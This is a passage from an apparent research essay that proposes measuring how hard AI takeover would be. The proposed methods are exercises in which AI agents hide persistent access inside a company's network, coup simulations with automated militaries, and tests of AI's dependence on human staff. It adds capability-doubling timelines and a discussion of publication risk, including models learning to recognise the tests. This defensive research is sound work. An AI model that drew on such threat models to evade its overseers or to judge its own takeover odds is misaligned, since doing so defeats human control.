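| A hidden operation by AI agents inside an AI company | The model, its computing power, and the number and tools of the security staff | How often agents keep secret access for 30 days, and how long staff take to find and remove them |
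| A coup by a head of government using AI | The share of the armed forces that is automated, and who can give it orders | The share at which the plotters win half the exercises |
| AI's dependence on human workers | The number of people at a data centre, a power station and a parts factory | How long each keeps working, and the fewest people it needs |

Cotra expects the hidden operation soonest. The coup probably needs the least capable AI, because the leader starts with so much power. The third subject limits how soon an AI could kill everyone and still survive. The study would leave out pathogens, because attackers would learn too much from realistic tests and because laboratory trials with harmless substitutes already exist.

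To study the first subject, researchers would build a sealed copy of a company's network, with real security staff and fake secrets for them to protect. If the success rate were near 50%, about 60 runs for each combination of model and defences would measure it to within 13 percentage points. To study the coup, researchers would need to run dozens of exercises with officers, judges and civil servants, then count how many automated weapons real armies own. For the third subject, operators could keep staff out of part of a site for as long as was safe and record what broke.

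Both sides should have the best available AI, since earlier experiments gave it only to the attacker. Repeating the study every year would show which side was gaining. If, to succeed half the time, attackers needed a model with a 100-hour horizon one year and a 200-hour horizon the next, the difficulty would have doubled. That would give a value for *d* in the earlier formula.

The study could also measure how often attacks succeed by methods the defenders had not anticipated. Before each round, the defenders would list every way they expected an attack to succeed. Researchers would then calculate the proportion of successful attacks that used a method not on the list. If that proportion rose with each new model, it would be some evidence for Soares's warning. If it stayed near zero as models improved, his critics would have a better case, though a superintelligence might still behave differently.

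None of these results is itself the takeover threshold, because keeping access to one company for a month is much easier than taking over the world. Experts would have to estimate how hard each remaining step would be, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They should give the answer as a range, such as a 10% chance that takeover requires less than four times today's capability, a 50% chance that it requires less than 64 times, and a 90% chance that it requires less than about 4,000 times. Those levels are two, six and twelve doublings away. AI would reach them in eight months, two years and four years if capability doubled every four months, or in 14 months, three and a half years and seven years if it doubled every seven months. Carrying out the takeover would take additional time. Anyone deciding when defences must be ready should use the low end of the range, because a plan based on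 the middle figure has an even chance of being too late.

### How much to publish

A study that found the weakest point in the world's defences would help anyone planning an attack. Hostile AI systems could use it too, since developers train models on published text. A model might learn to recognise the study's tests, or learn that a takeover was more likely to succeed than it had assumed. A finding that takeover would probably fail might instead deter a cautious AI.

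Sienicki and Sienicki deal with this by describing how barriers could fail without giving any procedure for causing harm. That is safe, but it limits what their analysis can measure. Computer security researchers use a compromise. When they find a flaw, they usually tell the manufacturer privately, give it a fixed period to release a fix, and then publish. Researchers studying takeover could publish their design, predictions and overall success rates at once, and give the details of each weakness only to those who could fix it. But some weaknesses, such as a constitution that lets one person command an automated army, would take years to fix, and voters would have to know about them before they could demand a change.

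Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking the results. Companies or governments might then exaggerate the danger to win money or power, or play it down to avoid regulation. Independent reviewers with full access could reduce this problem by checking whether the published figures match the private evidence.

### Which result would move the date most

In the earlier example, with capability doubling every four months, the hard route could succeed after 6.1 years and the slow route after 7.3, including five years of building. If the study found that the slow route needed an AI only a tenth as capable, that route could succeed 13 months sooner. This is still slightly later than the hard route, so the earliest date would not change. If the study found this about the hard route instead, the earliest date would move up to five years.

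Evidence that an attacker could skip the building stage would change the earliest date the most. The coup exercises might show that plotters can win with automated weapons that armies already own. If that cut the slow route's execution time from five years to six months, the earliest date would fall from 6.1 years to 2.8. If the study found that the building stage would take ten years, the earliest date would stay at 6.1 years, because an attacker could still take the hard route.
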